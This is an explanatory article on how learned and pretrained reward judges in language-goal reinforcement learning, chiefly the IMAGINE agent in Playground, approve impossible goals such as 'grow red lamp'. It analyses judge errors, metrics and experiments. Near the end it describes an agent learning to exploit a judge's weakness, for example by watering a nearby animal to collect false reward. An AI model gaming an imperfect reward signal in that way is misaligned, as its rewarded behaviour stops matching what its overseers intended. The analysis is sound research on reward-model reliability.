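# False successes when learned reward functions judge impossible or never-described language goals

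## What counts as a false success on a language goal?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Usually an engineer defines the task by writing the function that computes the reward. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") instead sets its own goals and learns to reach them, using what *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) describes as its own learning signals.

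Some autotelic agents express their goals as sentences. A sentence such as "grow any plant" covers many outcomes, and an agent that can recombine words can compose goals that nobody gave it. To check whether it has achieved a goal, the agent uses a judge, which is a learned function or a pretrained model. The judge takes the goal sentence and either a state of the environment or a whole trajectory (the sequence of states and actions), and outputs success or failure. A false success is an output of success on a goal that the agent did not achieve. The agent gets the same reward for it as for a real success.

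A verdict of success on a language goal is false when what happened in the environment doesn't match the goal sentence, given what its words mean to the people or programs the agent learned them from. This standard has to come from outside the agent. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) treats a goal as a pair: a compact numerical code for the goal, and a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards it. For language goals, that function amounts to a classifier with two outputs. In the survey's words, the function "defines what it means to achieve the goal". Taken literally, this leaves no room for false successes, because whatever the function rewards is the goal. Most sentences are easy to compare with what happened, but some aren't, and anyone who counts errors has to decide how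 to treat those.

### IMAGINE and its training loop

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that combines all the relevant parts in one small system. It moves around Playground, a simulated flat square, where it can grasp and release objects. Each scene holds three objects out of 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies, water and food. Every object is some shade of red, blue or green. The agent can make animals grow by bringing them food or water, but plants grow only with water, and furniture and supplies don't grow.

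A social partner is a person or program that tells the agent in words what it has just achieved. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023), which studies agents in the text environment ScienceWorld, formally defines the partner as a function that takes a trajectory and returns the goals accomplished in it. In IMAGINE, the partner is a hard-coded program that acts as a parent, and its descriptions are based only on the final state of each episode. By default, it accurately describes every goal the agent has achieved, except those excluded from its set of descriptions. Playground's grammar generates 256 achievable goals, and Colas and colleagues withheld 64 of them as a test set. For example, the partner never says "grow any tree", even when the agent has just watered a tree and the tree grew.

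Training repeats the following steps.

1. The agent picks a goal sentence, with equal probability from the goals it knows and the goals it has imagined, and passes it to the partner.
2. The partner sets up the scene. It puts in any object that the sentence names, adds a supply if the sentence begins with "grow", and fills the remaining places at random.
3. The agent acts until the episode ends and stores what happened.
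4. The partner describes the final state, for example "you grasp red door". The agent strips off the "you" and files "grasp red door" among its known goals.
5. The agent composes new sentences from the known ones. These are its imagined goals.
6. At intervals of 1,200 episodes, the agent retrains the judge on stored final states and the partner's descriptions of them.
7. The agent trains its policy, the function that chooses its actions, on stored transitions. It can first swap the goal it was pursuing for another one, known or imagined (this is hindsight replay), and the judge then supplies the reward.

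All the reward in this loop comes from the judge. The partner's descriptions keep correcting the judge on known goals, but they correct it on an imagined goal only if the partner later describes that goal. The agent discovers every goal in the partner's repertoire within the first epochs of training (an epoch is 600 episodes), and after that no description bears directly on an imagined goal.

### How the agent composes goals

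The rule for composing goals uses only words. Colas and colleagues took it from construction grammar, the theory that children learn language by finding the replaceable slots in familiar phrases. When two known sentences differ by exactly one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", the agent treats the differing words as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", which it has never been given as a description but can achieve by fetching water.

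The same swap turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp". Lamps don't grow in Playground, but the rule doesn't take the environment into account, so it can't separate possible goals from impossible ones. It also doesn't account for a word's role in the sentence. The pair "grasp any cat" and "grasp red cat" makes "any" and "red" equivalent under the rule, so "grasp any blue thing" can become "grasp red blue thing". Similarly, the pair "go top" and "go center" allows "go top left" to become "go center left".

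The agent should still imagine goals, because doing so raised its average success rate on the withheld test goals from 51% to 76%. The same procedure produces both the useful goals and the impossible ones.

### The 136 imagined goals

Once the agent has discovered everything the partner can describe, the rule yields 136 new sentences. Colas and colleagues list them all in a supplement to the paper. They fall into the following groups.

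| Kind of goal | Example | Number | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable, never described | grow any plant | 56 | Depends on what the agent did |
| Grow furniture or a supply | grow red lamp | 56 | Always failure |
| Odd place phrase | go center top | 12 | Depends on how one reads the phrase |
| Contradictory phrase | grasp red blue thing | 12 | Disputable |

The 56 achievable sentences are test goals. The other eight test goals contain the word "flower", which the partner never uses, so the agent cannot build them. The printed list has 58 entries for furniture and supplies, but it repeats two of them ("grow any water" and "grow green water"), leaving 56 distinct entries. These combine each of fourteen nouns (the ten pieces of furniture, water, food, and the category words "furniture" and "supply") with "any", "red", "blue" and "green". With the repeats removed, the four groups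 add up to 136.

Colas and colleagues call the share of imagined goals that the agent can achieve the "precision" of goal imagination, and put it at 45%. "Achievable share" is a safer name, because precision also has a standard meaning for judges. The printed list supports a slightly lower figure of 41%, or 56 of 136 goals. Colas and colleagues don't show their working, but they may have left a group of twelve sentences out of the total, since 56 of 124 is 45%. Two groups have twelve members, so the arithmetic can't show which one would have been left out.

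The requests to grow furniture and supplies are the simplest to judge. Growing something in Playground means increasing its size, and nothing the agent does makes a lamp bigger. On the project's web page, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) say in a video caption that the agent's attempt to grow furniture "does not work". The right verdict on "grow red lamp" is therefore failure in every state, and any success is false, so a researcher can count false successes on these 56 sentences without labelling any trajectories.

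Carrying water to a lamp is a sensible attempt for an agent that has seen animals grow and has never had a chance to learn that lamps differ. The attempt counts as a false success only if the reward function then rewards it.

Contradictory phrases are harder to classify. Eight of the twelve name two colours, and the other four name opposite directions, as in "go left right". Colas and colleagues classify them all as syntactically incorrect, and the web page describes going left-right as a meaningless goal. Suppose the agent is holding a red cat and the judge outputs success for "grasp red blue thing". If the phrase means one object that is both red and blue, the verdict is false, because every object in Playground has a single colour label. If it means something red or blue, the verdict is right. If it means nothing, it isn't clear that any verdict can be right or wrong. A count of false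 successes could include these phrases or leave them out, but they should be reported separately.

The supplement lists the place phrases as grammatical but unachievable, which seems too strict for four of them. "Go right bottom" reverses the words of "go bottom right", a real corner that the partner describes. If the judge outputs success when the agent stands in that corner, most English speakers would agree that the agent had succeeded. Counting the four reversed corners as achievable would raise the achievable share to 60 of 136, or 44%. The eight phrases with "center" are less clear. The partner has no zone named "center top", but the agent can go to the middle of the square's top edge. "Unachievable" here seems to mean that the grammar has no such zone, which is a weaker claim than the one about lamps. So of the 80 sentences outside the test set, only the 56 about growing furniture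 and supplies have an indisputable right verdict.

Achievable goals that nobody described can produce both real and false successes, and both can arise in Playground. Before it starts imagining goals, an agent that researchers ask to grow a plant brings food about as often as water, since either one makes animals grow. Only water makes a plant grow, so a verdict of success would be false if the agent brought food. Colas and colleagues report that the judge rewarded only the watering, which let the agent shift its behaviour towards water with no outside help. A judge that rejected every never-described goal would avoid false successes on those goals, but it would also prevent this kind of learning. Nor can the agent tell which goals are achievable from what its partner has left undescribed, because it composed both "grow any plant" and "grow any lamp" itself and the partner described neither.

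### Goals that fail because something is missing

An instruction can also be achievable in general but impossible in the current scene. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) introduces Little-Zoo, a text environment built on top of Playground, and defines a goal as an instruction together with a starting scene. "Grow lion" is feasible in some scenes but not in others, such as those without water, where the agent can't obtain the plants it needs along the way. Of the roughly 20 million combinations of instruction and scene, 80% are impossible, and the sample used in the experiments keeps that proportion.

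IMAGINE's partner prevents most of this by placing the named object in the scene, along with a supply for "grow" goals. Colas and colleagues modelled this arrangement on the way parents keep a task just within a child's reach. Because of it, we can reasonably sort IMAGINE's goals by sentence alone, regardless of scene. But the partner arranges the scene only for the goal the agent has announced. In hindsight replay, the judge also assesses other goals against the same stored transition, and the objects those goals name may not be there. For example, "grasp red cat" is a valid goal, but the judge should mark it as a failure in a scene with no cat.

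Little-Zoo also shows that impossible goals and false successes are separate problems. False successes require a judge that can be wrong, but Little-Zoo's success signal comes from the environment's own rules, not a learned judge. An agent that pursues an impossible goal there wastes an episode but never receives a reward for it.

### Measuring the judge's errors

Every verdict falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the agent achieved the goal and what the judge output. This table shows invented numbers for 1,000 verdicts on achievable goals.

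| | Judge outputs success | Judge outputs failure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal achieved | 90 true successes | 10 missed successes |
| Goal not achieved | 45 false successes | 855 true failures |

The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge calls successes: 45 / (45 + 855), or 5%. The precision of the judge is the share of reported successes that are real: 90 / (90 + 45), or 67%. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, here 90 of 100. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which works out as

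F1 = 2 × true successes / (2 × true successes + false successes + missed successes).

In the example that is 180 / 235, or 0.77.

If the same judge gives another 1,000 verdicts, all on impossible goals and with the same false-positive rate of 5%, it adds 50 false successes and 950 true failures. Precision drops to 90 / 185, or 49%, so more than half of the reported successes are now false, and F1 drops to 0.63. The judge is no more likely to err on any given failure, but it now faces more failures. Precision measured on one mix of goals is therefore a poor guide to precision on another, and an agent that imagines many impossible goals will give its judge a larger share of failures than the test set did.

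F1 has a more basic weakness here because its formula leaves out true failures. A set of only impossible goals has no true successes or missed successes, so F1 is zero whether the judge errs once or every time, and undefined if it never errs. Precision behaves the same way. Only the false-positive rate distinguishes a judge that occasionally reports that a lamp has grown from one that always does. Colas and colleagues evaluate IMAGINE's judge by its F1 on described goals and on withheld but achievable ones, so neither score can show how often it makes this error on impossible goals.

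The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per state or per episode, and a low rate per state can produce a rather high rate per episode. Gaven and colleagues score an episode as a success if any state in it satisfies the goal. This is harmless when the environment's rules decide. But if a learned judge wrongly approved 5% of states and its errors were independent, an episode of ten states would contain at least one false success about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Real errors probably cluster, since neighbouring states look alike, so the true figure would be lower.

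## Why would a judge trained on true descriptions approve an impossible goal?

IMAGINE's judge trains on correct labels because the partner's descriptions are accurate and complete. It can still be wrong about "grow red lamp" because none of those labels concern that sentence.

### Where the labels come from

At the end of an episode, the agent turns the partner's descriptions into training examples for the judge. It pairs each known goal with the final state and labels the pair 1 (positive) if the partner described the goal and 0 (negative) if it didn't. The negative labels rely on the partner describing every known goal that the agent achieved, so that an undescribed goal can be counted as a failure. The partner can describe 192 goals (256 achievable goals minus 64 withheld), so once the agent knows them all, each final state gets 192 labels, most of them negative.

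An imagined goal gets neither label. Suppose the scene holds a red lamp, some water and a red lion. The agent gives the lion the water, and the lion grows. The table shows the labels for a few goals in this scene. "Living_thing" is Playground's word for any animal or plant.

| Goal | Did the agent achieve it? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| grow red lion | Yes | 1 |
| grow red animal | Yes | 1 |
| grasp red lamp | No | 0 |
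| grow red living_thing | Yes | None |
| grow red lamp | No | None |

The partner leaves out "grow red living_thing" because Colas and colleagues withheld it for testing, and "grow red lamp" because it is never true.

If the agent treated the partner's silence as failure for imagined goals too, the judge would get a correct negative label for "grow red lamp" in every episode, but also a wrong one for "grow red living_thing" in this scene. Leaving imagined goals out of the training data avoids such wrong labels, but then the judge always has to extrapolate from other sentences to decide whether a lamp has grown, and no later label corrects it.

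Training biases the judge towards rejection. The agent retrains the judge on batches in which about 20% of the examples for each known goal are positive. If the judge had no useful information about a sentence, we might expect it to output a score of around 0.2, which counts as failure because it is below 0.5. This is only a tendency, since neural networks can give confident outputs on unfamiliar inputs, but it suggests that a false success usually requires something in the scene that resembles a real success.

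### How the judge reaches a verdict

IMAGINE's judge works in four steps.

1. A recurrent network, which reads the sentence one word at a time, turns it into a list of 100 numbers called an embedding. This network learns from the same labels as the rest of the judge.
2. A single layer turns the embedding into an attention vector. This holds one weight between 0 and 1 for each feature in the description of an object.
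3. The judge multiplies each object's features by these weights and passes the result through a small network, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. The same network scores all three objects.
4. If any object scores above 0.5, the verdict is success.

Write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the descriptions of the three objects, α(g) for the attention vector of goal g, and f for the scoring network. The judge is then

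R(s, g) = OR[ f(s₁ ⊙ α(g)), f(s₂ ⊙ α(g)), f(s₃ ⊙ α(g)) ]

where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature, and OR gives 1 if the largest score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each description contains the object's type, position, colour and size, and whether the agent is holding it. It also contains the position of the agent and the state of its gripper, plus the change in every one of these features since the episode began.

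The scoring network never receives the sentence, so the attention weights have to carry all of the meaning of "grow red lamp". It also receives only one object at a time, so it can't combine the lamp's type with the lion's growth and score the combination as a lamp that has grown. Colas and colleagues also tried a judge that received the whole scene as one flat list of features, which allows such mixing, and it performed much worse even on known goals.

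The lamp's description doesn't include the position of the water either, so the scoring network can't detect that the agent has put water on the lamp. It can detect that the agent is nearby with its gripper closed. For "grow red lamp" to be a false success, a single object, either the lamp or something else in the scene, has to score above 0.5 on its own features.

### The lamp and the lion

The scene with the lamp, the water and the lion can arise when the agent announces "grow red lamp", because the partner provides the lamp and a supply and picks the third object at random. If the partner draws evenly from the 32 object types, 10 of which are animals, the third object is an animal in about 31% of scenes. Suppose it is a red lion and the agent waters it.

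Colas and colleagues plotted examples of the attention vectors for one trained judge. For "grow" goals, attention is on the change in an object's size. The weight on the object type named in the goal is close to 0, while the weights on the other types are high. With the goal "grow red lamp", a lion therefore keeps its type feature, which the scoring network has learned to treat as a sign of the wrong object. A lamp's type feature drops to nearly zero, so nothing marks the lamp as wrong.

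The scores below are invented, but they show how the verdict can go either way.

| Object | Size change | Score if the type binds firmly | Score if the type binds weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lamp | None | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Red lion | Larger | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Blue water | None | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Verdict | | Failure | Success |

If the judge binds "grow" to a size change and "lamp" to the object type, it rejects both candidates because the lamp hasn't grown and the lion is the wrong type. But if the weight on the lion's type is only 0.3 when it should be close to 1, the type mismatch counts for less, and the judge mostly registers a red object that has grown. The lion's score then passes 0.5, and the judge reports that the agent has grown a lamp. Because a type mismatch acts as a veto in this design, anything that weakens the type words pushes the judge towards approval.

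This error would tend to repeat, because the judge measures the change in size from the start of the episode. The lion still counts as having grown in every later state, so each of those states would be another false success. The scene doesn't have to contain a lamp, since the formula checks only whether some object passes. The 14 goals that begin with "grow any", such as "grow any lamp", are more prone to this error because colour doesn't matter and only the type can exclude the lion.

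There is some reason to expect weak binding. In the partner's descriptions, "lamp" follows only "grasp", and the "grow" sentences all name animals except "grow any red thing" and its blue and green versions. So the sentence network never has to encode a piece of furniture after "grow". When Colas and colleagues projected the goal embeddings onto a two-dimensional map, the sentences grouped mainly by verb and then by colour, with little visible grouping by object type. "Grow red lamp" could therefore easily sit near "grow red lion".

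That evidence is fairly weak, though. The map compresses 100 numbers into two and shows a single training run. The judge also gets known goals right almost every time, which it couldn't do without distinguishing "grow red lion" from "grow red cat". In an early version of the paper, Colas and colleagues tested the agent in scenes designed to reveal whether it was attending to only one word. For "grasp red tree", such a scene could contain a red tree, a red cat and a green tree. The agent succeeded 98.1% of the time, against 97.5% in ordinary scenes. The test measures the agent's behaviour and covers only known goals, but the result is hard to explain if type words had little effect on the reward. It remains uncertain whether a type word keeps its effect after a verb that it never followed in training.

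### What the plants suggest about lamps

The agent's experience with plants gives the best indication of how the judge treats new "grow" goals. The partner uses "tree", like "lamp", after "grasp" but never after "grow". Yet the judge rewarded the agent for watering plants but not for feeding them, so the agent came to favour water.

In both cases the agent carries a supply to the plant, but only the watered plant gets bigger. The judge seems to have linked "grow" to the change in size and applied this to nouns it had never encountered after that verb. A lamp's size never changes, so such a judge should decide that the lamp has not grown, however much water the agent brings. This is an inference from the plant result, as Colas and colleagues report no verdicts on lamps.

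It does not explain the lion. A judge that responded to size changes but ignored object type would still reward an agent trying to grow a tree for watering it and not for feeding it, so the agent would still learn to bring water. The shift towards water is therefore good evidence that "grow" binds to a change in size, but much weaker evidence that "tree" or "lamp" binds to the object type.

The agent's success rate on plant goals also rose, but this is only modest evidence that the judge used the type. Animals grow with either food or water, so they are easier to grow than plants. If the judge had ignored the type, it would have given the same reward for growing a nearby animal, and the agent might have settled for that. But when the agent announces a plant goal, only the third object can be an animal, and it is one in about a third of scenes, so most of the reward would have come from plants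 even if the judge had ignored the type.

Plants also had an advantage over lamps, because the judge should have received some positive labels for growing plants, under a different sentence. "Grow any red thing" is one of the goals the partner describes, and Playground's grammar makes it true when a red tree grows. Lamps don't grow, so the judge can't have received any positive labels for growing them.

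This suggests that IMAGINE's judge would usually reject "grow red lamp", and that its false successes would mostly come from scenes where the agent had grown something else. When the agent announces the goal itself, such a scene can occur only if the third object is an animal or a plant, which happens about 63% of the time (20 of 32 types), and the agent then makes it grow. How often the judge errs in those scenes would have to be measured.

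### Contradictory phrases and unknown words

For "grasp red blue thing", even the right way to extrapolate is unclear. The closest known sentences are "grasp any red thing" and "grasp any blue thing", in which the third word gives the colour. The judge might ignore "red", because it stands where "any" usually does, and approve any blue object in the agent's grip. It might produce weights that accept either colour, or it might reject everything. All three would fit the training labels equally well, so the outcome could depend on chance factors such as the networks' random starting values. Colas and colleagues expect that separately trained judges might disagree about meaningless goals for much the same reason, but they did not test this.

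The judge can output only success or failure, even when a sentence is meaningless, and its verdict doesn't indicate that the sentence was unusual.

Unknown words cause a different problem. The partner never uses the word "flower", and the judge generalises badly to goals that contain it. Colas and colleagues explain that the new word disturbs the encoding of the whole sentence. The network has separate weights for each word, which start at small random values. Training never changes the weights for a word that never appears, so the judge receives "grow red flower" as "grow red" followed by noise. If the noise leaves the object type unconstrained, any red thing that grows will pass. The noise could also suppress the wrong features and lead the judge to miss real successes.

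This problem arises only when someone other than IMAGINE supplies the goal sentence, as researchers do when they test the agent on flowers.

### Why pretrained judges err differently

A model pretrained on a large body of text or on captioned images has usually encountered words such as "flower" and "lamp" many times. Its training data may also show that lamps don't grow, which IMAGINE's judge cannot learn from descriptions of successes. Pretrained judges have other weaknesses, however.

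Many of these judges reward similarity between the agent's trajectory and the instruction. One part of a vision-language model turns the trajectory into a vector u, and another turns the instruction into a vector v. The reward depends on the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is high when the vectors point in similar directions. A trajectory can therefore get a high reward for having a lot in common with the instruction, even if the agent failed to carry the instruction out.

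In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) treat an instruction as a set of constraints on the agent's actions, the states it passes through and the order of events. A trajectory fulfils the instruction only if it satisfies every constraint, and it is a partial match if it satisfies only some. Even the short instruction "cut down the tree" contains two constraints, one on the action and one on the object, so an agent that cuts down something else satisfies one of the two.

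A judge that gives a single score tends to give partial matches a reduced reward instead of none. A threshold doesn't fully solve the problem, because a middling score could mean that the agent did half the task, or that it did the whole task but the model recognised it poorly. The 2023 paper also included a judge trained directly to classify matches. Its training data consisted of 5,000 clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge that crowdworkers had annotated, along with deliberately difficult negative examples. Huang and colleagues still observed this judge rewarding partial matches.

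The scene with the lamp and the lion is a good candidate for this kind of error. Each word of "grow red lamp" matches something in the scene, since something has grown, something is red and there is a lamp, but no single object satisfies all three. IMAGINE's judge has some protection because it scores each object separately, but a model that summarises a whole image in one vector lacks this protection.

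*FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023) describes this weakness as a "bag-of-words" problem. A model of this kind can recognise a person and a hat but miss that the person is wearing the hat. It also gives "do A then B" and "do B then A" almost the same vector. One likely cause is that the negative captions used in training seldom differ from the right caption by only a relation or the order of two words. If so, the problem resembles IMAGINE's, because the training data lacks the negatives that would teach the model the distinction.

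Order matters most when one step makes another possible. In one room of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent needs a key to open a locked door. A judge that ignores order can reward the agent for walking to the door without the key, even though the door is still locked.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested for such errors directly in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They took the pretrained models CLIP, which compares images with text, and X-CLIP, which compares video with text, and fine-tuned them on expert play in three game environments. They then took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions and altered them so that they no longer matched. They ran trajectories backwards, negated instructions ("do not..."), swapped the order of two joined tasks, or cut one of the two tasks from either the trajectory or the instruction. The models still gave the altered pairs high similarity scores.

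In the same paper, Huang and colleagues attribute part of this to shared words. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word and can be close together in the embedding space, even though their outcomes are very different. The model may also give high scores to unfinished tasks. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, the agent may get a high score once it has the tool. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge also received rewards for falling off cliffs.

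The 2024 paper counts any reward for an unfulfilled instruction as a false positive, however small, but a judge that outputs success or failure produces a false success only if the score passes its threshold. The judges also made the opposite error in Minigrid, an environment made of simple abstract shapes, where they often failed to reward agents that had reached the goal. Huang and colleagues attributed this to images unlike those in the models' pretraining. CLIP and X-CLIP date from 2021 and 2022, and their scores are a poor guide to how today's much larger multimodal models handle word order.

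Other pretrained judges don't compare vectors at all. Lubana and colleagues feed a representation of the trajectory to a large language model and use the probability that it assigns to the instruction as the reward:

log P(instruction | trajectory) = Σ log P(wordₙ | trajectory, earlier words)

They compared this reward for a correct trajectory with the reward for alternatives, including the same trajectory reversed, a single frame repeated throughout, and a trajectory from a different task. They report that the correct behaviour scored higher than several similar but incorrect ones, so a pretrained model can detect differences that a bag-of-words model would miss.

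An impossible goal, however, has no correct trajectory, so the highest score will go to whichever failure best fits the sentence. For "grow red lamp", this is probably the trajectory where the agent carries water to the lamp, because someone watching would guess that the agent was trying to make it grow. A judge of this type could therefore reward the attempt itself. The sentence's probability also depends on how common it is. A language model may give a strange request a low score whatever the agent does, which would help to reject impossible goals but would also penalise unusual goals that the agent can achieve.

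The most direct approach is to ask a model whether the agent has succeeded. Lubana and colleagues describe a judge based on the vision-language model Flamingo that receives the agent's observations with the question "has the task finished yet?" and answers true or false. Such a model might be biased towards yes. A question like "has the lamp grown yet?" presupposes that lamps can grow, and if most questions in the model's training data suited their images, it would have had little training in rejecting false premises. This is a conjecture, and the tests in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* can't settle it because they measured similarity scores rather than answers to questions. A simple check would be to ask about the lamp in a scene where nothing has grown. A judge that approves because of partial matches should then be less likely to report success, while a judge biased towards yes would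 still approve.

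## How do impossible goals and false successes change what the agent practises?

An agent that pursues an impossible goal, such as growing a lamp, wastes the episode even if its reward function is perfect. If the reward function wrongly marks the attempt as a success, the agent also learns something false, and it may apply that lesson to other goals because it uses the same policy for all of them. A better reward function would prevent the false lessons but not the wasted episodes, so the two effects need separate estimates.

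### Episodes that cannot succeed

IMAGINE takes half of its goals from the imagined set, and the paper's supplement classes 80 of the 136 imagined goals as unachievable or ungrammatical. If the agent samples evenly within that set, the share of its episodes that target these goals is

0.5 × 80 / 136 = 29%,

or about 176 episodes in every epoch of 600. This applies once the agent knows every goal that the partner can describe. The figure depends somewhat on definitions. Counting only the 56 requests to grow furniture and supplies lowers it to 21%. The pseudocode that Colas and colleagues give also differs a little from their main text, because it draws each goal from the known and imagined goals pooled together. With 192 known goals, that would make the share 80 of 328, or 24%.

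A judge that makes no mistakes gives zero reward in all of these episodes, whatever the agent does, so the agent can't learn anything about the goal from its rewards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which studies language models trained with faulty automatic checkers, describes a similar case in which a checker rejects every answer in some domain and training on that domain can at best plateau. That checker rejects right answers, whereas the agent has no way to achieve an impossible goal involving a lamp.

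The judge and the policy can still learn about other goals from an episode with an impossible goal. If the agent waters a lion while it is supposed to be growing a lamp, it gets useful data about lions. So the share of practice lost is probably smaller than the 29% of attempts that can't reach their announced goal.

### What happened when the generator changed

Colas and colleagues tested how much the quality of imagined goals matters by comparing versions of IMAGINE's goal generator, with ten training runs for each. The standard version uses the word-swapping rule. The low-coverage version randomly discards half of the goals that the rule produces. The low-precision version keeps them all and adds a string of random words for each imagined goal outside the test set. The oracle version uses only the test goals, including the eight "flower" goals that the rule can't produce. The random version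 replaces every imagined goal with random words.

The three middle columns below are estimates from these descriptions and assume even sampling. The last column compares success on the test goals with that of agents that never imagined goals.

| Generator | Imagined goals | Episodes on unachievable goals | Tries per achievable imagined goal in 600 episodes | Success on test goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
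| Standard | 136 | 29% | 2.2 | Significant gain |
| Low coverage | About 68 | 29% | 4.4 | Significant gain |
| Low precision | About 216 | 37% | 1.4 | No significant gain |
| Oracle | 64 | 0% | 4.7 | On par with standard |
| Random | About 136 | Nearly 50% | Almost none | No significant gain |

Lost episodes alone probably don't explain these results. The oracle recovers the 29% of episodes that the standard generator uses on unachievable goals and gives each test goal about twice as many tries, yet it did no better. The low-precision version loses only eight percentage points more of its episodes than the standard one, yet the significant gain disappeared.

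One possible explanation is that the agent needs a minimum amount of practice on each goal, which the standard generator provides and the low-precision version doesn't. The kind of unachievable goal may also matter. An agent that tries to grow a lamp has to fetch a supply and carry it to an object, as it does to grow a tree, but a string of random words gives it nothing in particular to practise. The difference may also be partly noise. Ten runs is a small sample, and Colas and colleagues tested each generator against no imagination, so a significant gain for one generator and a non-significant gain for another don't establish that the two differ.

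A second measure somewhat supports the idea that the kind of goal matters. Colas and colleagues counted how often agents ended an episode in a state that matched a training goal, whether or not they were aiming for it. With the standard generator, this count was about the same as without imagination, but it was lower with the low-precision and random generators. All the imagining agents spent half of their episodes on known goals, so the difference must come from the other half. Colas and colleagues attribute it to meaningless goals, which left less time for meaningful interactions. Presumably, an agent trying to grow a lamp still picks up objects along the way, and an agent given a random sentence does so less often.

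The comparison can't separate the effects of lost episodes from those of wrong rewards because each new generator changed both. The random sentences gave the agent more goals it couldn't achieve and gave the reward function more sentences it might wrongly mark as achieved. Colas and colleagues don't report how often the reward function marked these sentences as achieved, so either problem could explain why the gain disappeared.

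The oracle result is more informative because the oracle removes both harms. It didn't beat the standard generator, so the net harm from trying the rule's unachievable goals was too small to show up in success on the test goals. However, the oracle had its own handicap, because it spent about 6% of its episodes on "flower" goals, which the judge interprets badly.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of harm by adding one more kind of agent. It would imagine the usual 136 goals, but the environment's rules would override the learned reward function on the unachievable ones so that they never earned a reward. Comparing this agent with ordinary IMAGINE would measure the harm from wrong rewards. Comparing it with an agent that imagined only the 56 achievable goals would measure the effect of losing episodes to unachievable ones.

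### The case for trying to grow furniture

Impossible goals may also have benefits. Colas and colleagues compiled an "extra set" of interactions in which the agent brings food or water to a piece of furniture or to another supply. None of these interactions achieves a goal, but a person watching would see them as purposeful. Agents that imagined goals performed them more often than agents that didn't. The oracle did not increase these interactions, because its goals never mention growing a lamp or a door.

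Colas and colleagues see this as a sign of healthy exploration and compare it to a child trying to feed a doll. The argument has some force, because an agent that attempted only goals it knew to be achievable would never learn to grow plants.

The count is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the extra set consists of attempts at things that don't work. An agent that pursues more impossible goals will tend to score higher on it almost by definition. The count also doesn't separate the effects of curiosity from those of false reward. If the judge wrongly approved whenever the agent stood beside a lamp with water, the agent would learn to do this more often and its exploration score would rise. The score would fall if the judge instead approved the growth of a nearby lion, because the agent would learn to leave the lamp alone.

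The low-coverage agents unexpectedly explored the test interactions more than the standard agents did, although they imagined only half as many of the test goals. Colas and colleagues suggest that the low-coverage agents had more time to master each goal, and take this as an argument for choosing goals by learning progress instead of evenly. Their explanation fits the estimate of 4.4 tries per epoch, against 2.2 for the standard agents. With even sampling, a false success affects what the agent learns about a goal but not how often it practises that goal.

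### Rare successes make most reports false

The harm from wrong rewards depends partly on the judge's precision, which falls as real successes become rarer. Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of attempts that really succeed, t the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. Out of all attempts, the judge correctly approves a share b × t and wrongly approves a share (1 − b) × f, so

precision = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f).

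We take realistic values of t and f from LMA3, an autotelic agent whose judge is a pretrained language model. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) estimates the judge's recall at 91% and its false-positive rate at 9%, using 100 trajectories labelled by people. Only 44 of those trajectories were failures, so the false-positive rate is based on about four errors and is rather uncertain. The table applies these rates to 1,000 attempts at a goal.

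| Base rate of real success | Real successes approved | False successes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 455 | 45 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 91 | 81 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 89 | 9% |
| Impossible goal | 0 | 90 | 0% |

Successes made up 56% of the labelled trajectories, which is close to the table's top row. An agent that has just imagined a difficult goal starts much lower down the table, so most of its early rewards for that goal may be false. If the goal is achievable, the agent can move up the table as it improves, but only if it learns more from the real successes than from the false ones. This is plausible when the false successes reward many unrelated behaviours and the real ones keep rewarding the same behaviour. For an impossible goal, precision stays at zero however long the agent trains.

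The agent can't easily tell the goals in the bottom two rows apart. The judge reports success on 9.0% of attempts at the impossible goal and 9.8% of attempts at the goal that the agent achieves once in 100 attempts. Even with the judge's exact false-positive rate, the agent would need nearly 5,000 attempts at a goal before the difference exceeded two standard errors, and IMAGINE would never collect that many at 2.2 attempts per epoch.

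Trying repeatedly and keeping an approved attempt doesn't avoid the problem. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses this method for language models that produce many answers to a question and use an imperfect judge to select one. If the judge approves every correct answer but also some wrong ones, the chance that the selected answer is correct approaches a ceiling as the number of answers grows. The formula above with t = 1 gives this ceiling, which is about 10% for a base rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 9%. False negatives only slow the approach to the ceiling.

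These calculations treat the judge's errors as random, but an agent that learns from its rewards can start to produce them systematically. Suppose IMAGINE's judge is only weakly sensitive to object type and approves "grow any lamp" whenever something in the scene grows. At first the agent triggers this error by accident, but after a few rewards it can look for an animal or a plant to water. About 63% of the scenes for this goal contain one, so the false-positive rate over the agent's attempts could rise from a few percent to more than half without any change in the judge.

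There is some evidence that errors of this kind do more damage. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies language models that reward their own answers. At the same overall noise level, errors that depended on the model's output harmed training substantially more than errors that were independent of it.

### Replay searches for errors

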